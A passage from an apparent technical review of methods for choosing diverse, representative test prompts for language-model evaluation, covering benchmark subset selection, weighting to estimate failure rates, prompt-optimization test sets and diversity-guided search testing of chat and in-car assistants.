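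Realism filters face a similar difficulty. Anthropic distinguishes oddities that a test requires, such as giving the model unusual authority, from avoidable ones, such as implausible user behavior or inconsistent tool responses. A filter for Petri should remove only the avoidable kind, which made it hard to calibrate. In the stress test, the conflict between two values is necessary, but treating a chatbot as a bank is avoidable. Better wording may not be enough, either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that more natural prompts did not make whole audits harder to tell from real use, because the scenarios were still harmful and the conversations were still unnaturally structured.

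An older remedy from active learning is to multiply each example's usefulness by its density, meaning its average similarity to the rest of the pool. In the six-prompt pool from the worked example, the density is 0.48 for each poetry prompt, 0.24 for the coding and arithmetic prompts, and 0 for the garbled one. The garbled prompt's score falls to zero, but the coding and arithmetic prompts also lose half their value relative to poetry. When density weighting is combined with the similarity penalty, the range of λ that gives one prompt on each topic shrinks from 0.467–1.333 to 0.464–0.480. It is safer to use density once, as a filter that first drops any prompt whose nearest neighbor has a similarity below 0.2. This removes only the garbled prompt, and every λ above 0.467 then gives one prompt on each topic.

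Density in a synthetic pool reflects what the generating models tend to write, so it is better to measure density against real user requests. Even then, a density filter removes new kinds of requests that have no close neighbors yet.

Prompts can also be filtered by a minimum usefulness score. The stress test's threshold of 1.5 serves this purpose but, like the comparison of two chatbots, it misses failures that the models share. When a user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, all the OpenAI models gave much the same refusal, which the judges found contrary to the specification's rules on presenting different perspectives. If all five models fail on 1.1 percent of the 410,000 scenarios, the pool contains about 4,500 shared failures. The group with high disagreement among the OpenAI models contains about 1,300 of them, or 5.1 percent of its 26,295 scenarios. Most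 shared failures therefore lie outside that group, though some may be near-copies that the deduplication removed.

An evaluator can pick at random from the farthest prompts instead of deleting any. *Randomized Greedy Algorithms and Composable Coreset for k-Center Clustering with Outliers* (2023) does this with a group slightly larger than the expected number of outliers. If a pool contains 50 broken prompts and each pick comes from the farthest 100, at least half of the picks will be sound on average. But the evaluator has to guess how many prompts are broken, and any given rare prompt becomes less likely to be chosen.

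Rahn and colleagues score categories of requests rather than single odd prompts. They describe a category in words, use a model trained on real user queries to generate many requests that fit it, and measure how badly the responses break a principle on average. A failure that depends on one peculiar wording has little effect on this average, but even a rare category can score high if real users could run into the failure in many ways. An evaluator could apply the same test to an outlier by writing ten natural versions of it and checking whether the failure persists. This takes ten more queries and may lead the evaluator to dismiss a real failure that needs an exact combination of details.

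Human review is the most flexible but slowest filter. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 prompts that tests 225 clauses of OpenAI's specification. At least one researcher checked each prompt for realism. At a minute per prompt, checking that set would take about 10 hours, while checking all 43,960 scenarios from the stress test would take more than 730. Reviewing a random sample of 300 scenarios would take five hours and estimate the share that are defective to within about 6 percentage points.

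Guo and Wolfe's prompts are simple and everyday, yet GPT-5.4 Thinking failed on 13 percent of them. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* also spreads its tests over a specification's clauses, with 205 for Anthropic and 197 for OpenAI, but puts models under adversarial pressure over several turns. Testing clause by clause covers rarely used rules without requiring bizarre prompts, but a pool of prompts that includes outliers is better suited to finding situations that no clause covers.

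## Shrinking benchmark suites without distorting scores

Unusual prompts help less when a small set must give the same scores as a large one. Developers may run dozens of benchmarks on each new version of a model, so a small subset that preserved the scores would save most of the cost. Yao and colleagues compared ways of choosing such a subset. They collected 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction following and tool use, and ran 18 models on them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose subsets of 70 to 200 prompts, fewer than one in 300, and checked whether the models scored the same on them as on the full set.

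Their best rule was facility location, applied to embeddings of each prompt together with its reference answer or tests. The name comes from planning problems, such as deciding where to build warehouses so that every customer has one nearby.

### Covering the pool

Facility location gives a set S the value

f(S) = Σᵢ max sim(i, j), with the maximum taken over the prompts j in S

where i runs over every prompt in the pool. Unlike a similarity penalty, facility location compares a candidate with the whole pool, and favors one that resembles many prompts that the chosen set does not yet cover. The formula contains no usefulness score, though an evaluator can add one.

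Suppose a pool holds 100 prompts: 30 of type A1, 30 of type A2, 39 of type B and one odd prompt, X. Each prompt has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.8 to others of its type. A1 and A2 prompts have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. The table shows how much one more prompt of each type would add to f at each step, if we choose A1 when A1 and A2 tie for the first pick.

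| Candidate | First pick | Second pick | Third pick | Fourth pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 43.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 43.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 37.5 | 27.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| X | 10.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

After A1 and B, facility location selects a prompt from A2. This raises that prompt's highest similarity to any selected prompt from 0.5 to 1, and that of the other 29 prompts in A2 from 0.5 to 0.8, for a total gain of 0.5 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.2. Selecting X would add only 0.9, because it would raise only X's own highest similarity, from 0.1 to 1. K-center selection picks X third because X is farther from the selected prompts than any prompt in A2 is.

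Facility location still picks X fourth, before a second prompt of any type, so it delays an outlier but does not exclude it. The delay is longer in a large pool, because an isolated prompt can add at most 1 after the first pick, while a prompt that brings 300 others closer by 0.01 each adds 3. A subset of 200 prompts from 61,498 should therefore contain few isolated ones, but a subset that is large relative to the variety in the pool will include them.

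### How many neighbors each prompt keeps

Using the similarities between all pairs causes a problem that Yao and colleagues call saturation. Almost any prompt has some similarity to most of the pool, so the first few picks collect most of the value and later picks add very little. In the example, the first pick provides 43.2 of the 80.8 points that four picks reach. Yao and colleagues therefore keep only each prompt's t highest similarities and set the rest to zero, where

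t = α · n / k, rounded up

for a pool of n prompts and a budget of k. If the chosen prompts shared the pool equally, each would cover n/k prompts, and α = 1 keeps that many similarities. For 80 prompts from 61,498, that is 769.

Saturation returns if α is too large, but if it is too small, each prompt covers only a few others, all candidates add about the same amount, and the order of selection becomes arbitrary. At the extreme of t = 1, every prompt in the example resembles only itself and adds exactly 1, so X is as good a first pick as any other.

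An evaluator therefore has to tune α, much like λ. Yao and colleagues tuned it on 12 of their models and measured errors on the other six, rotating the groups. Facility location can choose prompts without any model results, but tuning α this way requires them.

Their main version also sets the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero. No prompt can represent one from another benchmark, which pushes the selection to spread across benchmarks regardless of the embeddings. They also ran facility location without this restriction, and it still clearly beat random selection at every budget.

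### How well the scores held up

Yao and colleagues estimate a model's score on a benchmark by averaging its scores on the prompts chosen from it. They measure the error as a percentage of the true score, for the overall average and for each of the five areas.

A subset can give an accurate overall score even when its scores in individual areas are far off. If a model's true scores are 50 in coding and 50 in mathematics, and the subset gives 60 and 40, the overall score is right although each area is off by 20 percent. Yao and colleagues therefore average the sizes of the errors across areas, so that an overestimate in one area cannot cancel an underestimate in another.

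| Selection rule | Area error, 80 prompts (%) | Overall error, 80 prompts (%) | Area error, 200 prompts (%) | Overall error, 200 prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 14.1 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| DPP, centered embeddings | 26.6 | 7.7 | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| DPP, cosine similarity | 40.5 | 12.9 | 39.5 | 11.8 |
| K-center | 29.0 | 13.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| Random | 21.3 | 8.4 | 17.4 | 7.9 |
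| Hardest prompts | 69.2 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 67.8 |

An area error of 14.1 percent is still large, because a true score of 60 would typically come out near 51 or 69. Such a subset could track large changes during development but could not distinguish between two similar models in one area.

A diversity rule can distort scores more than random selection does. With 80 prompts, k-center selection did worse than random on both measures, as expected from a rule that picks isolated prompts early. With 200, it did better than random by area but still worse overall. The two DPP rows use the same rule on different similarity tables. The better one first subtracts the average embedding from every prompt's embedding, which removes what the prompts have in common. Yao and colleagues tried six DPP versions, and with 80 prompts all six had larger area errors than random selection.

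Choosing the hardest prompts gave the worst estimates, and a larger budget barely helped. Another top-K rule, which picks the prompts whose results correlate best with models' overall scores, had an area error of 48.6 percent with 80 prompts. Yao and colleagues found that prompts chosen by such score-based rules cluster within a single benchmark, because nothing in the rules discourages it. Clustering is probably not the only reason the hardest prompts gave poor estimates, since prompts that most models fail would make every model look weak even if they came from all 35 benchmarks.

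Yao and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than difficulty for preserving scores. They did not count types of failure, so their results do not show which selection rule would find more of them.

Random selection was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because each benchmark counts equally in its area's score, however few prompts it has. The two largest benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, hold 42 percent of the pool, while AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, holds 30 prompts, so a random subset of 80 would usually include none of them. Picking two or three random prompts from every benchmark would be a fairer baseline, but the comparison does not include it. Some of facility location's advantage may come from spreading prompts across benchmarks rather than from choosing well within them.

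The choice of embeddings also affects the error. Yao and colleagues ran facility location with embeddings learned from the models' right and wrong answers, which should reflect shared weaknesses better than text embeddings do. With 80 prompts, the overall error was 14.1 percent, compared with 5.0 percent for text embeddings. Eighteen models were too few to learn from, and the similarities changed a lot depending on which models were used. With 200 prompts, the two kinds of embedding had about the same area error.

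The same method can rank whole benchmarks by how much each adds to those already chosen. In a ranking of 35 benchmarks, MMLU came first. MMLU-Pro, the second largest, came 25th because MMLU already covered most of it. AIME 2025 came eighth and AIME 2024 came 34th. A developer could use such a list to decide which benchmarks to drop.

### Predicting the full score from old results

An evaluator who has many models' results on the full benchmark can use them to predict a new model's full score from a few prompts, instead of averaging its scores on those prompts. The choice of prompts may then matter less. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at most 50 prompts per model. Choosing prompts at random and fitting a regression to older models' results cut the error by 37 percent compared with a plain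 average. Searching 10,000 random subsets for the best one increased the reduction only to 42 percent.

These savings depended on the new models resembling the old ones. When the new models were stronger than any with known results, most methods did no better than the plain average of a random sample. This is a serious limit, because evaluators often most want to test new models. Facility location on text depends less on old results, but Yao and colleagues tuned and tested it on models from the same group of 18, so its accuracy on much stronger models is also uncertain.

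Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found that careful selection can still help. Their greedy rule closely resembles the similarity penalty. A question's relevance is the amount of information its results give about models' overall scores, and its redundancy is the average amount of information its results share with those of each question already chosen. Because both are amounts of information, subtracting one from the other makes more sense than subtracting a cosine from a failure score, but dividing relevance by redundancy worked better.

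With results from 30 older models, this rule predicted scores on right-or-wrong benchmarks better than random selection did with the same kind of regression. The rule favors questions of medium difficulty, so a model much stronger or weaker than those 30 might pass or fail them all. Bowyer and colleagues therefore advise against using their subsets for such models.

### Forbidding similar pairs

Kjorvezir and colleagues, in *Consistent and Distinctive*, use a hard threshold instead of a penalty. They link any two prompts that are too similar, then look for the largest set that contains no linked pair, known as a maximum independent set. The threshold also determines how many prompts remain. They define it as a percentile of the distances between prompts in the benchmark, so unlike a fixed λ, it adjusts to the scale of the embedding model's distances.

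The study tested 2,563 combinations of benchmark, embedding model, distance measure, threshold and search program, using published results for 66 models on four benchmarks of 446 to 1,000 prompts. Subsets from the strictest threshold averaged 70 prompts, and their model rankings had an average correlation of 0.905 with the rankings from the full benchmarks. Looser thresholds that kept 245, 429 and 593 prompts gave correlations of 0.974, 0.992 and 0.997.

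The correlation fell below 0.95 in 16 percent of the combinations. Of these cases, 65 percent involved IFEval, which tests whether models obey checkable instructions such as a word limit, and 28 percent involved GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. 85 percent of the cases occurred at the two strictest thresholds. Kjorvezir and colleagues suggest that on IFEval, similarity in text does not reliably predict similarity in performance. For example, a request for a poem and a request for a business letter may both test the same word limit.

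They argue that such departures can improve on the full benchmark, which may be biased toward topics with many similar questions. Suppose a science benchmark has 60 chemistry questions, 20 on physics and 20 on biology. Model P answers 80 percent of the chemistry questions correctly and 50 percent of the others, while model Q answers 60 percent of the chemistry questions correctly and 75 percent of the others. P scores higher on the full benchmark, by 68 percent to 66, but Q scores higher if each subject counts equally, by 70 percent to 60.

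The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show which ranking is better. If 60 percent of users' questions are about chemistry, P should rank higher, as it does on the full benchmark. The argument also makes the method hard to fault, since agreement with the full benchmark counts as accuracy and disagreement as a correction. The strictest thresholds leave the smallest subsets, whose rankings would be less stable under any selection rule. A comparison with random subsets of the same size would help show whether the disagreements are corrections or effects of subset size, but Kjorvezir and colleagues do not report one.

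There is also some doubt about which prompts they kept. The paper's formula links two prompts when their distance is at or above the threshold, which would forbid distant pairs and keep similar ones, the opposite of the stated aim. The subset sizes do not rule this out, because at the strictest threshold, 70 prompts that all lie close together seem at least as easy to find as 70 that all lie unusually far apart. The mistake may be only in the written formula, but until someone checks the code, the results are weak evidence about diverse subsets.

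Kjorvezir and colleagues warn that with any such method, heavy pruning may drop prompts that test rare but important abilities, which matters most for safety. They also warn that someone could pick, from the many settings these methods offer, the one that favors a particular model, so they recommend publishing the settings before running any models.

### Recovering the failure rate with weights

The average score on a diversified set does not estimate how often a model fails in use, because the set's mix of prompt types depends on the selection rule rather than on what users ask. Suppose 90 percent of users' requests are routine and 10 percent involve dates. If the model fails on 2 percent of routine requests and 40 percent of date requests, its failure rate in use is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40, or 5.8 percent. A diversified set of 100 prompts might contain 50 of each type, which would give an expected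 failure rate of 21 percent.

| Type | Share of use | Share of set | Expected failures | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 50% | 1 | 1.8 |
| Dates | 10% | 50% | 20 | 0.2 |

The set produces 21 failures, an apparent failure rate of 21 percent. To correct this rate, the evaluator weights each prompt by its type's share of use divided by that type's share of the set. The weighted total is 1 × 1.8 + 20 × 0.2, or 5.8 failures per 100 prompts, which matches the true rate.

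*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies the same correction to real data in its study of security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. Skills with bundled scripts made up 11.5 percent of the collection but 40 percent of the sample, so each received a weight of 0.29. This and similar adjustments lowered the share of skills with flaws from 38.7 to 27.3 percent, close to the 26.1 percent that an automated check found in the full collection.

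A larger sample does not remove the need for weights. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), an experiment estimated people's satisfaction with chatbot responses from a sample that contained too many rejected responses. Without weights, the estimate stayed wrong as the sample grew, but its margin of error shrank, which made it look more certain.

Weights by type work only if the prompts within each type are a fair sample of it. If a greedy rule picks the strangest date questions, a weight of 0.2 corrects for how many were picked, but the score still reflects unusual questions. One can instead weight each chosen prompt by the number of pool prompts closest to it, as the Anchor Points method does with clusters. In the pool of 100, the four picks would receive weights of 30, 39, 30 and 1, so X would count for 1 percent of the score instead of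 25. This assumes that one prompt can represent its whole group, which is not guaranteed.

A safer design groups the prompts for diversity, then samples at random within each group. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes a method that does this with k-center groups and weights the results by group. The sample still covers the whole pool, and the weighted results give an unbiased estimate of the pool's failure rate.

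Sampling by group can also make the estimate more precise. In the date example, the typical error is about 2.3 percentage points with 100 random prompts and 1.9 with 50 routine and 50 date prompts. The best split, called Neyman allocation, samples each group in proportion to its size times the spread of its results. In this example, it uses 72 routine prompts and 28 date prompts, and the typical error falls to about 1.8 points. The spread is unknown before testing, so *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimates it from a second model's answers. On average, this method needed 22.9 percent fewer expert labels than random sampling to reach the same precision.

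### Keeping a chance for every prompt

Active testing chooses prompts one at a time, using what earlier results revealed, and corrects the average afterward. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, draw each prompt at random with a probability that is higher where they expect larger errors. The result of the m-th pick then receives the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1)

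where N is the size of the pool, M is the budget and q is the probability with which the program chose that prompt. If every remaining prompt is equally likely, q equals 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. With a budget of 20 from a pool of 10,000, a first pick that was twice as likely as average gets a weight of about 0.5.

The correction does not work for a strictly greedy rule, just as it does not work for top-K selection. A greedy rule always picks the top-ranked prompt, so q is 1 and every weight is 0.002 or less. Even if all 20 prompts failed, the estimated failure rate would be close to zero.

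Diversity is still possible, because q may depend on the prompts already chosen. An evaluator could compute penalized scores as before, convert them to probabilities, and use these to sample a prompt instead of taking the top-scoring one. But estimating a failure rate does not require diversity. Kossen and colleagues note that the ideal probabilities are proportional to each prompt's true error. If errors are 0 or 1, an ideal sampler would pick only failures, perhaps all of the same type, and the weights would still give the exact failure rate.

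In practice the probabilities are guesses, and a bad guess can distort the estimate. If the first of the 20 picks was one-tenth as likely as average to be chosen, its weight is about 10, and a failure on that prompt would raise the estimated failure rate by 50 percentage points. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness in a related method, where a few failures can carry most of the weight and the estimate can miss failures that the sampling rarely produces.

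Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. Berrada and colleagues usually improved on random sampling, but they did badly in one test on film reviews with many incorrect labels. A mislabeled review probably looked easy, so it had a low chance of selection and a large weight, and the model's correct answer was then scored as wrong. When they estimated the size of the error from a single run, their 95 percent intervals contained the true error 88 percent of the time, so such intervals can be somewhat too narrow.

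One way to limit the weights is to draw a small share of the prompts completely at random. If that share is 10 percent, no weight can exceed 10. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use this safeguard and add another. A model that takes little compute predicts the error on every prompt in the pool, and the labeled prompts are used to correct those predictions rather than to estimate the failure rate on their own. This gave more accurate estimates and narrower intervals on tabular and image data, but they did not test it on language models.

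All these weights recover the failure rate of the pool, which equals the failure rate in use only if the pool resembles what users write. If other models generated the pool, the evaluator also needs a sample of real requests to learn how common each type is. If users often send a type of request that the pool lacks, no weight can correct for the omission.

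## Choosing test items while prompts are being optimized: a weight that declines

A small test set can also guide automatic prompt optimization, in which a program looks for the instruction that makes a model do a task best. A second model proposes several wordings, the program scores each one on a few test questions, and the second model sees the scores before proposing more. Both the wordings and the questions are prompts, so we call the wordings instructions and the questions items. Ma and colleagues ran ten rounds with eight new instructions in each, and scored them on 20 items from a pool of about 200.

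The choice of items affects which instructions the search keeps and uses to build later ones. In the Navigate task, for example, the goal is to determine whether a series of moves ends where it began. With a fixed random set of items, the search ended with an instruction to calculate the final coordinates, and accuracy on new items was 74 percent. With items chosen by Ma and colleagues' method, it ended with an instruction to update the position according to the direction faced, and accuracy was 92 percent.

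### Adding discrimination to coverage

The method, called POES, looks for a set S of 20 items with a high value of

Σ u(i) + λ · C(S)

where the sum runs over the items in S and C(S) is facility-location coverage of the pool. The discrimination score u(i) is high for items that should separate the two best instructions found so far.

The discrimination score comes from item response theory, which statisticians developed for exams. Each instruction has an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and the program estimates both from the results so far. The predicted chance that the instruction gets the item right is

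p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Ma and colleagues score an item by the symmetric KL divergence between the two best instructions' predicted results. In this model it simplifies to

u = (θ₁ − θ₂) · (p₁ − p₂)

Suppose the two abilities are 1 and 0. An item of difficulty 0.5 gives chances of 62 and 38 percent and a score of 0.245. A very easy item, of difficulty −3, gives 98 and 95 percent and a score of 0.03.

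Ma and colleagues added coverage to keep date questions from filling the set, but their score depends on an item's difficulty, not its subject. A logic problem as hard as the date questions gets the same score. So without coverage, the set narrows toward one level of difficulty, and toward one subject only if difficulty correlates with subject. Each pool also comes from a single benchmark task, so on Navigate, coverage can only spread the items over different navigation problems, and it measures their similarity by shared words.

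### How far the weight falls

The weight follows the schedule

λ = 0.5 / (1 + α · n)

where n is the number of rounds completed since the program stopped choosing items at random, which it does for the first two or three rounds. Ma and colleagues don't give a value for α, but they report that λ ends between 0.3 and 0.5. Reaching 0.3 after seven rounds requires an α of about 0.095. The table compares that schedule with a much steeper one.

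| Rounds completed | λ if α = 0.095 | λ if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Even at the lowest reported value, coverage keeps 60 percent of its starting weight, so the experiments tested a mild decline at most.

The weight on coverage declines because the estimates of ability and difficulty are based on few results at first. The program can compare the texts of the items from the start, so it relies more on coverage until the estimates improve.

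Research on training data supports this order. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) argues that typical examples help most when the labeling budget is small, and atypical ones when it is large. In *Uncertainty Herding*, Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024) use a rule that starts close to pure coverage and shifts toward the examples the model is least sure about. When its settings were held fixed, the rule did worse than pure coverage on small budgets and worse than pure uncertainty on large ones. The shift depends on how informative the model's confidence has become and how close together the labeled examples lie, rather than on a fixed schedule. Zhou and Bilmes, in *Minimax Curriculum Learning*, had earlier reduced the weight on diversity from one training stage to the next, while making the training sets larger and harder.

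The comparison with active learning is weak in one respect, because active learning keeps the varied examples from early rounds in the training set. POES always holds 20 items, so each new one replaces an old one, and the early variety can disappear.

The difficulty estimates also improve only for items the search has used. With three random rounds and at most five replacements in each of the next seven, a run uses no more than 95 of the 200 items. There are no results for estimating the difficulty of the rest, so the argument for covering them is as strong in the last round as in the first.

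The balance between coverage and discrimination doesn't depend on λ alone, because the discrimination scores change too. If the gap in ability between the two best instructions halves from 1 to 0.5, the highest possible score falls by about 75 percent, from 0.245 to 0.062, while λ falls by 40 percent at most. Ma and colleagues expect the best instructions to converge during a search, and they don't mention rescaling the scores. If the program uses the formula as written, coverage could count for more relative to discrimination at the end of the search than at the start, even though λ has fallen.

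### Narrowing at the wrong moment

The set narrowed in the one run that Ma and colleagues describe in detail. On Navigate, the first set mixed problems of one or two steps with problems of six or more. By the tenth round, most items had three to five turns. That makes sense for ranking, since very easy and very hard problems rarely separate two good instructions. But if a new instruction began to fail on easy problems, the program would have few items that could detect it. Only one item changed between rounds five and ten, so the search had several rounds to adapt to nearly the same set.

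Tuning on a small set of items can lower scores on new ones. In *MAGE* (2026), instructions optimized on 30 examples scored 34.0 percent on new items, while the starting instruction scored 62.4 percent. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two instructions that each scored 16 out of 24 on development items but differed by 8.34 percentage points on 120 new ones. The average loss may be smaller. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited instructions gained 7.9 points on the items used for tuning and 5.2 on others.

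More varied tasks would not prevent every such loss. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) attributes its shortfall to choosing the winning instructions on only 24 tasks with a noisy judge. Under those conditions, some instructions win by luck, however varied the tasks are.

*APEX* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of a narrow set. It sorts items by whether the last five instructions tried on them all passed, all failed or had mixed results. The tests used IFBench, a benchmark of checkable constraints on a response, and the test set contained only kinds of constraint that were absent from the items used for the search. The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

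| Items used in the search | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting instruction) | 38.5 |
| Only items that recent instructions all failed | 30.3 |
| Random | 42.9 |
| Random among all-failed and mixed items | 47.3 |
| Full APEX method | 52.3 |

Searching on only the hardest items produced a worse instruction than the original. Choosing items to cover different types of constraint did somewhat better than choosing at random, but much worse than the full method. On this benchmark, an item's record of passes and failures was a better basis for selection than its constraint type.

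APEX also reserves part of each test for items that the current instruction should pass, to catch any that a new instruction gets wrong. This share grows whenever the search finds a better instruction, within limits. POES instead drops easy items as its search proceeds.

A simpler safeguard is to compare the best instructions at the end on items that the search never used. Scoring the top five on 100 such items takes 500 model responses, compared with 1,600 for a search that runs ten rounds of eight instructions on 20 items.

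The case for a falling λ is weaker when an evaluator wants to collect different types of failure. Better estimates make it easier to find failing prompts late in a search, but by then another failure of a known type adds little. Lim, Sanner and Guo's derivation for search results implies a diversity weight that rises as relevant documents accumulate.

### How much of the gain comes from coverage

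Ma and colleagues tested POES on 36 tasks, with three random seeds for each. With POES, the final instructions averaged 88.2 percent on new items, 6.2 points more than with the best rival selection method. POES also had the highest average in all six combinations of three search programs and two models.

These gains come from the whole system, which includes the random start, the discrimination score and limits on how fast the set changes. To separate the effects of the parts, Ma and colleagues removed them or held them constant, one at a time, on five tasks. The averages below come from their results for each task.

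| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 88.5 |
| No random start | 83.0 |
| No coverage (λ = 0) | 82.2 |
| Fixed λ, replacement limit and threshold | 75.7 |

Removing coverage from the full system lowered accuracy on all five tasks, by 6.4 points on average. In the paper's own breakdown, coverage accounts for only 0.8 points, but that figure matches the difference between the version without coverage and the version without the random start. The 6.4 points are the better estimate of what coverage adds, because they come from a comparison with the full system.

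The version that held the coverage weight λ at 0.5 scored 12.8 points lower than the full system, but it also fixed the number of items the program could replace and the improvement it required before replacing one. The full system's λ stayed between 0.3 and 0.5, so the other two settings probably caused most of the loss. Ma and colleagues varied six settings in a separate test, but not the starting weight or α. Their results support having a coverage term but don't show whether its weight should decline.

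The size of the benefit is uncertain too. On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with awkward numbers, the full system scored 90.9 percent in one batch of runs and 74.2 in another, both with 20 items. Ma and colleagues caution against comparing scores across batches, but a difference of almost 17 points on one task means that the average benefit of 6.4 points across five tasks could change considerably in a repeat. They also measured only accuracy, so we don't know whether coverage exposed more types of mistake.

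### A fixed set in which λ favors hard items

Nian, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization*, choose the items once, before the search begins. Their method, SESS, gives a set S the value

Σⱼ w(j) · max sim(i, j), with w(j) = 1 − λ · c(j)

where j runs over the pool, the maximum is over the items i in S, and c(j) is the model's confidence on item j, from 0 to 1. The weight w(j) sets how much it matters that S contains something similar to item j.

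λ has the opposite effect here to the one it has in POES. At λ = 0 every item has a weight of 1, and the rule selects only for coverage. As λ rises, covering items that are easy for the model counts for less. For an item with a confidence of 0.9 and another with 0.1, the weights are 0.55 and 0.95 at λ = 0.5, and 0.1 and 0.9 at λ = 1. Even at λ = 1 the rule still rewards coverage of the hard items, so extra copies of the same item add nothing. Bae and colleagues' rule for training data has the same form, with uncertainty as the weight.

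Nian and colleagues ran searches on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The small sets held 75 items for mathematics and 20 for science, and the large sets held 262 and 40. They tried only two values of λ, and compared them with random selection and with two rules that take the hardest items and ignore coverage. One rule measures confidence by the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and the other uses the confidence the model reports.

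| Selection rule | Small sets (%) | Large sets (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.7 | 66.3 | 66.0 |
| Coverage only (λ = 0) | 65.8 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Coverage weighted toward hard items (λ = 0.5) | 67.8 | 66.4 | 67.1 |
| Hardest by probability of the correct answer | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Hardest by the model's stated confidence | 67.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

Coverage alone did worse than random selection. Weighting it toward hard items added 2.5 points, but the best average came from a rule with no coverage. That rule uses stated confidence, while the λ = 0.5 rule uses the probability of the correct answer, so it is fairer to compare the λ = 0.5 rule with the other hardest-items rule, which also uses that probability. In that comparison, coverage added 1.5 points for small sets and 0.1 for large ones. This is consistent with coverage mattering most for small sets, but with two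 runs per setting, differences of this size could be due to chance. The science scores also come from all 198 questions, including the 20 or 40 used in the search.

Choosing the hardest items worked here but ruined the search in APEX, because the two groups define "hard" differently. Nian and colleagues measured difficulty by the model's confidence when it had to answer directly, and a good instruction can get the model to solve many of these hard items by working through the steps. In APEX, the hard items were those that five successive instructions had failed to solve, so they do little to distinguish a better instruction from a worse one.

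Ma and colleagues compared POES with SESS, which chooses a fixed set in advance. Across 27 reasoning tasks, average accuracy was 81.7 percent with SESS, 80.9 percent with a fixed random set, and 89.3 percent with POES. SESS thus gained little over random selection, so most of POES's advantage on these tasks must come from something other than coverage alone.

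## Testing chat and car assistants: fewer failures, more types

The studies of prompt optimization measured accuracy, not types of mistake. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) counted both failures and types of failure in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*. They ran the same search with and without a reward for diversity, which makes this the most direct measurement so far of how many fewer failures, and how many more types, a search finds when diversity is rewarded.

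The study has three parts. SafeQA sends harmful requests to a language model and counts unsafe answers as failures. NaviQA asks an in-car assistant to find a restaurant, hotel or other place. CarQA asks an assistant to change settings such as windows, lights and seat heating. NaviQA and CarQA each use an open-source system (I) and an industrial one from BMW (II), which makes five systems. Each system ran on three or six language models, giving 18 configurations. Each method had two hours per run and six runs per configuration. Sorokin and colleagues report more than a million tests in total, but they also report about 900 tests per run, and 576 runs at that rate would be about 520,000.

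### How the search works

The program builds each test from a list of features instead of choosing from a ready-made pool of prompts. The features include the type of place, the cuisine, the minimum rating, the politeness of the request and any missing words. NaviQA's features allow 11.7 million combinations. A language model turns each list into a request, so that "bar, Italian, rating 4, polite" becomes "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

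The original program, STELLAR, uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies its best tests and keeps the most successful results. In the group's earlier paper, *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), it found 2.5 times as many failures as rival methods on average. But it looks only for bad responses, so it tends to stay near its past successes. The new versions, STELLAR-D and STELLAR-DS, work as follows:

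1. The program draws 20 random feature lists and sends the resulting requests to the assistant.
2. It scores each response for quality, and each request for its distance from the nearest failure in an archive of past failures.
3. It creates new tests by swapping features between two promising tests and changing some features at random, then scores these tests too.
4. It replaces the weakest tests with new ones. STELLAR-D draws the replacements at random, while STELLAR-DS draws several candidates for each place and takes the one farthest from the archive.
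5. It keeps the best tests for the next round, and archives a new failure if its distance from every archived one exceeds 0.2.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat until time runs out. The archive, the distance reward and the replacement step come from *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020). Picking the farthest candidate in step 4 is new and amounts to greedy k-center selection from a small random batch.

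Because every request comes from a feature list, the distance reward cannot lead the search to arbitrary gibberish. Some features do add typos, filler words or sound-alike words on purpose, as in "where eye can pay contactless". Two experts found 93.5 percent of 50 sample navigation requests valid, but they checked these requests before the search, so the figure doesn't show whether the distance reward later led the search to invalid ones.

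### A Pareto front instead of a weight

The program treats distance as a separate objective and never adds it to the quality score, so it needs no λ. Suppose four tests have these scores, where higher is better for the tester:

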